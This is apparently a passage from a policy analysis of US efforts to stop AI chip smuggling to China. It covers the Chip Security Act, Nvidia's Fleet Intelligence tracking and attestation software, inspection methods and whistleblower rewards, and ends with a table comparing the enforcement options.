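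The weak point is that audits are an allowed option. Supermicro audited Company-1, and prosecutors say the auditors counted dummy machines. The amendment strengthens operators' statements by requiring a US-headquartered operator to certify that it continuously controls the chips, including during repair and disposal, when a few GPUs could leave a data centre as "defective" parts. But that condition would not have applied to OBON or Flying Tiger, which were not American.

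Under Huizenga's text, Commerce also may not read the law as directing it to require a kill switch (which would let someone disable a chip remotely), geofencing (which would stop a chip working outside a set area), or location mechanisms that need physical changes to hardware. Foundries are exempt unless they also design the chip. Commerce can waive the requirements if it finds, among other things, that they put an undue burden on US competitiveness, provided that it gives Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

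Commerce would have to send Congress a report within 210 days of enactment, propose a rule within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year. If the president signs the bill in late December 2026, the report would be due in July 2027 and the final rule by the end of that year. Chips sold in the meantime might never have to report their location, unless Commerce applies the rule when someone re-exports them.

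The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expects the Chip Security Act to have a small public cost. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts that cost at 10 extra BIS employees and $12 million over 2026 to 2031, about the price of 43 servers in the Earthmade order. It puts private costs below $214 million, the threshold for reporting a burden on business. The private estimate leaves out the cost of adding location checks to licensed chips, which is a large part of the cost, because under the budget rules CBO does not count export licence conditions as a burden that the government imposes. The estimate mostly covers the cost to other companies of handing over information they already have.

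The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. In July, a news item republished by Senator Banks's office reported that the bill would go into the Senate version of the annual defence bill. By November the Senate version included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), and the Trump administration had discussed the chip measures with lawmakers without endorsing them.

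In early December Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed to include it in the final package. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, cites people familiar with the matter who say the bills changed very little in the negotiations. Both chambers still have to pass the package, as they have every year for half a century, and the president has to sign it.

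The AI Overwatch Act, a companion measure, could make the Chip Security Act harder to enforce. It would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and Eastland reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s there. Both reduce the lawful supply, which would give more buyers a reason to try the brokers whose shipments the Chip Security Act's tracking is meant to catch.

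### Nvidia's objections and its own software

When some policymakers wanted exported chips to contain kill switches, Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). The company argued that hackers would find and use any such feature. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* extends the argument to location checks, which it says could weaken the systems that the chips run. An industry group that includes Nvidia also called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

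The argument against a kill switch is strong, because anyone who stole the means of triggering it could shut down a hospital's or a bank's servers. It applies poorly to a reply sent to a landmark, which gives nobody control of the chip. An attacker can still probe any code that listens for outside messages, which is a reason to keep that code small and open to inspection. The June 2026 text asks Commerce to prioritize security and confidentiality when it considers stronger mechanisms.

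Nvidia has since weakened the claim of infeasibility by building a tracking system. It described the software in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia presents it mainly as a free tool for managing data centres that monitors temperature, power use and faults. The customer installs a small software agent on each server, which reads data from the GPUs and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The agent changes nothing on the machine, and Nvidia publishes its source code.

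Nvidia did not explain in its announcement how the service locates a chip. According to TechRound, Nvidia measures the delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers, and compares the accuracy to that of other internet services. That would probably distinguish Johor from Shenzhen, but not one warehouse in Johor from another.

The service also checks each GPU's identity. The GPU signs measurements of its configuration using certificates stored on the device, and an Nvidia server compares them with the expected values. This check, called attestation, runs daily or on demand. A dummy server fitted with serial-number stickers from a real one could not pass it. But the service supports attestation only on the Blackwell generation and its successor, Vera Rubin. The older H100s and H200s, which make up much of the hardware in the US cases, can appear in the inventory without that signed proof.

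Jacobs judged in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the tool was unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to install it. Nvidia partly addressed this criticism on 30 November 2026. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States will have to use Fleet Intelligence and will be able to show BIS inspectors which chips they have and where. Nvidia will also inspect sites after delivery.

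Nvidia disclosed no penalty for a customer that refuses to enrol. It also gave no timetable and did not explain exactly how it would verify locations during an audit, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, while Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000. The requirement is aimed at neoclouds, so it might not have applied to the property company and the trading company that were among the front buyers in the US indictments.

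A smuggler will remove the software if the owner is able to. Preventing removal means placing it deeper in the chip, where security specialists are most worried about hidden flaws. One option is to let the owner remove it and treat a loss of contact as a warning. The House text points toward this option, since the final rule may require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a product has stayed out of a restricted country.

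GPUs would often fail to report for innocent reasons, because operators switch servers off, lose network connections and send GPUs for repair. If 1% of 100,000 GPUs failed to report in a given week, somebody would have to explain 1,000 cases, or 100 for each of the ten employees in CBO's estimate. Smuggling on the scale alleged in the Supermicro case would stand out, though. The $510 million worth of servers that prosecutors traced to China over a few weeks in 2025 must have contained several thousand GPUs, and all of them would have failed to report from the declared site.

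### What a rebuilt server can still report

A GPU's key is in the chip, so it stays there when someone moves the module to another server. A false brand like the one in the Houston case would fool an inspector with a list of serial numbers, but it would not change the GPU's electronic identity. If a buyer in another country later connected the GPU to the internet and enrolled it in Fleet Intelligence, perhaps without knowing its history, Nvidia could match it to the original sale.

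A Chinese buyer who knows that a chip was smuggled will not enrol it in location checks, and may never connect it to an outside network. The useful sign of smuggling is therefore that a chip which had been reporting from Malaysia, for example, stops reporting. Location checks do almost nothing about chips that never reported, which include most of those that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had already taken into China by the end of 2025.

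A stack of high-bandwidth memory could not report either, because it has no signing key of its own and cannot run an agent. If someone removes it from its package or ships it without one, only paperwork connects it to its maker. Power supplies, chassis and network cards would also report nothing. The House text leaves out ordinary processors and network switch chips, although they often contain electronics that could respond to a message.

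The bill also would not stop diversion of dies made for a front company. The designer decides whether a chip contains a key, and a designer that is lying to its foundry will not add one. Because the bill exempts the foundry, BIS's existing presumption about advanced dies is still the main protection on that route. The bill also excludes gaming cards, unless they are designed or marketed for data centres.

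### Inspectors and informers

Someone has to act on the information that all of these measures produce. In fiscal year 2025, BIS had about $191 million for all its work, including licensing, less than the penalty Applied Materials agreed to pay a few months later. It had about a dozen export control officers abroad to cover a trade that passes through at least as many countries.

More staff would be cheap compared with the hardware. CBO assumes that each BIS employee costs $240,000 a year, less than the price of one H100 server in the Earthmade order. At that rate, 50 more inspectors would cost $12 million a year, although posting them overseas would cost more. The five-country licence requirement makes the staff shortage worse, because since 19 November BIS has had to review sales that it previously did not.

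An inspector's method matters as much as the number of inspectors. Dummy servers do not run, so the officials who visited Company-1's warehouse in December 2025 could have chosen machines at random and asked someone to switch them on. If half of the machines had been dummies, the chance of ten randomly chosen machines all working would have been about one in a thousand. If the warehouse had lacked enough electricity for this test, the officials would have learned that the servers were not in use.

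Inspectors also need the host country's permission, and they tend to arrive late. Someone who works for the smuggler or the seller may know about the diversion much earlier. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Republican Senator Mike Rounds introduced with Democratic Senator Mark Warner, would pay such people for information. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, a news report from May 2026, says that a whistleblower whose original information led to a successful case could get 10% to 30% of the fines collected. On a penalty the size of Applied Materials', that would be roughly $25 million to $76 million.

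The bill would also forbid employers from dismissing or harassing staff who lawfully report violations. BIS would have to set up a secure way to submit reports within 120 days and open a formal investigation of any credible report within 60 days. A fund made up of export-control fines would pay for the rewards, so they would not need a yearly budget.

A law that rewards whistleblowers is probably the best option when a manager suspects a customer and decides not to ask, because the manager's colleagues may know. In the Taiwanese case, a reward might have encouraged one of the unsuspecting staff on the site visit to ask more questions. At Supermicro in the United States, the compliance employees who put holds on shipments could have reported their doubts under such a law if a superior had removed the holds.

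A share of the fine is worth little to a tipster if the defendant is a shell company in Kuala Lumpur with an empty bank account, so the bill would produce more tips about large manufacturers than about brokers. It might also bring in weak claims from people hoping for a payment, and the 60-day deadline would require BIS to assign scarce staff to any that looked credible. The Senate has passed the bill, which at that point still needed a House vote. It is not among the three chip bills that press reports place in the defence package.

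The options reach different routes, and the table gives a judgement on each, assuming that someone enforces the measure:

| Option | Forged end user | Reseller stock | Parts | Rebuilt hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory resale clause | Weak; a liar will sign it | Useful if each buyer must pass it on | Can cover any part, but breaches are hard to see | Weak |
| Approved distributors | Weak if the front buyer claims to be the end user | Strong if stock can go only to approved companies | Useful for GPUs and memory, impractical for chassis | Weak once the hardware has left approved hands |
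| Duty to trace, or presumption against the exporter | Strong incentive to check, at some cost to honest buyers | Strong | Useful for GPUs, poor for anything without an identity | Useful while the GPU can be identified |
| Location checks | Strong for chips that should be reporting | Useful only once someone installs the chips | GPUs only; memory and dies report nothing | Strong if the GPU reports, otherwise only its silence helps |
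| More and better inspections | Strong if inspectors switch machines on | Useful in warehouses | Useful at factories and repair shops | Useful if inspectors read the chip's identity, not the label |
| Whistleblower rewards | Strong against large sellers, weak against shell companies | Moderate | Moderate; factory staff may see the leak | Depends on someone in the workshop talking |
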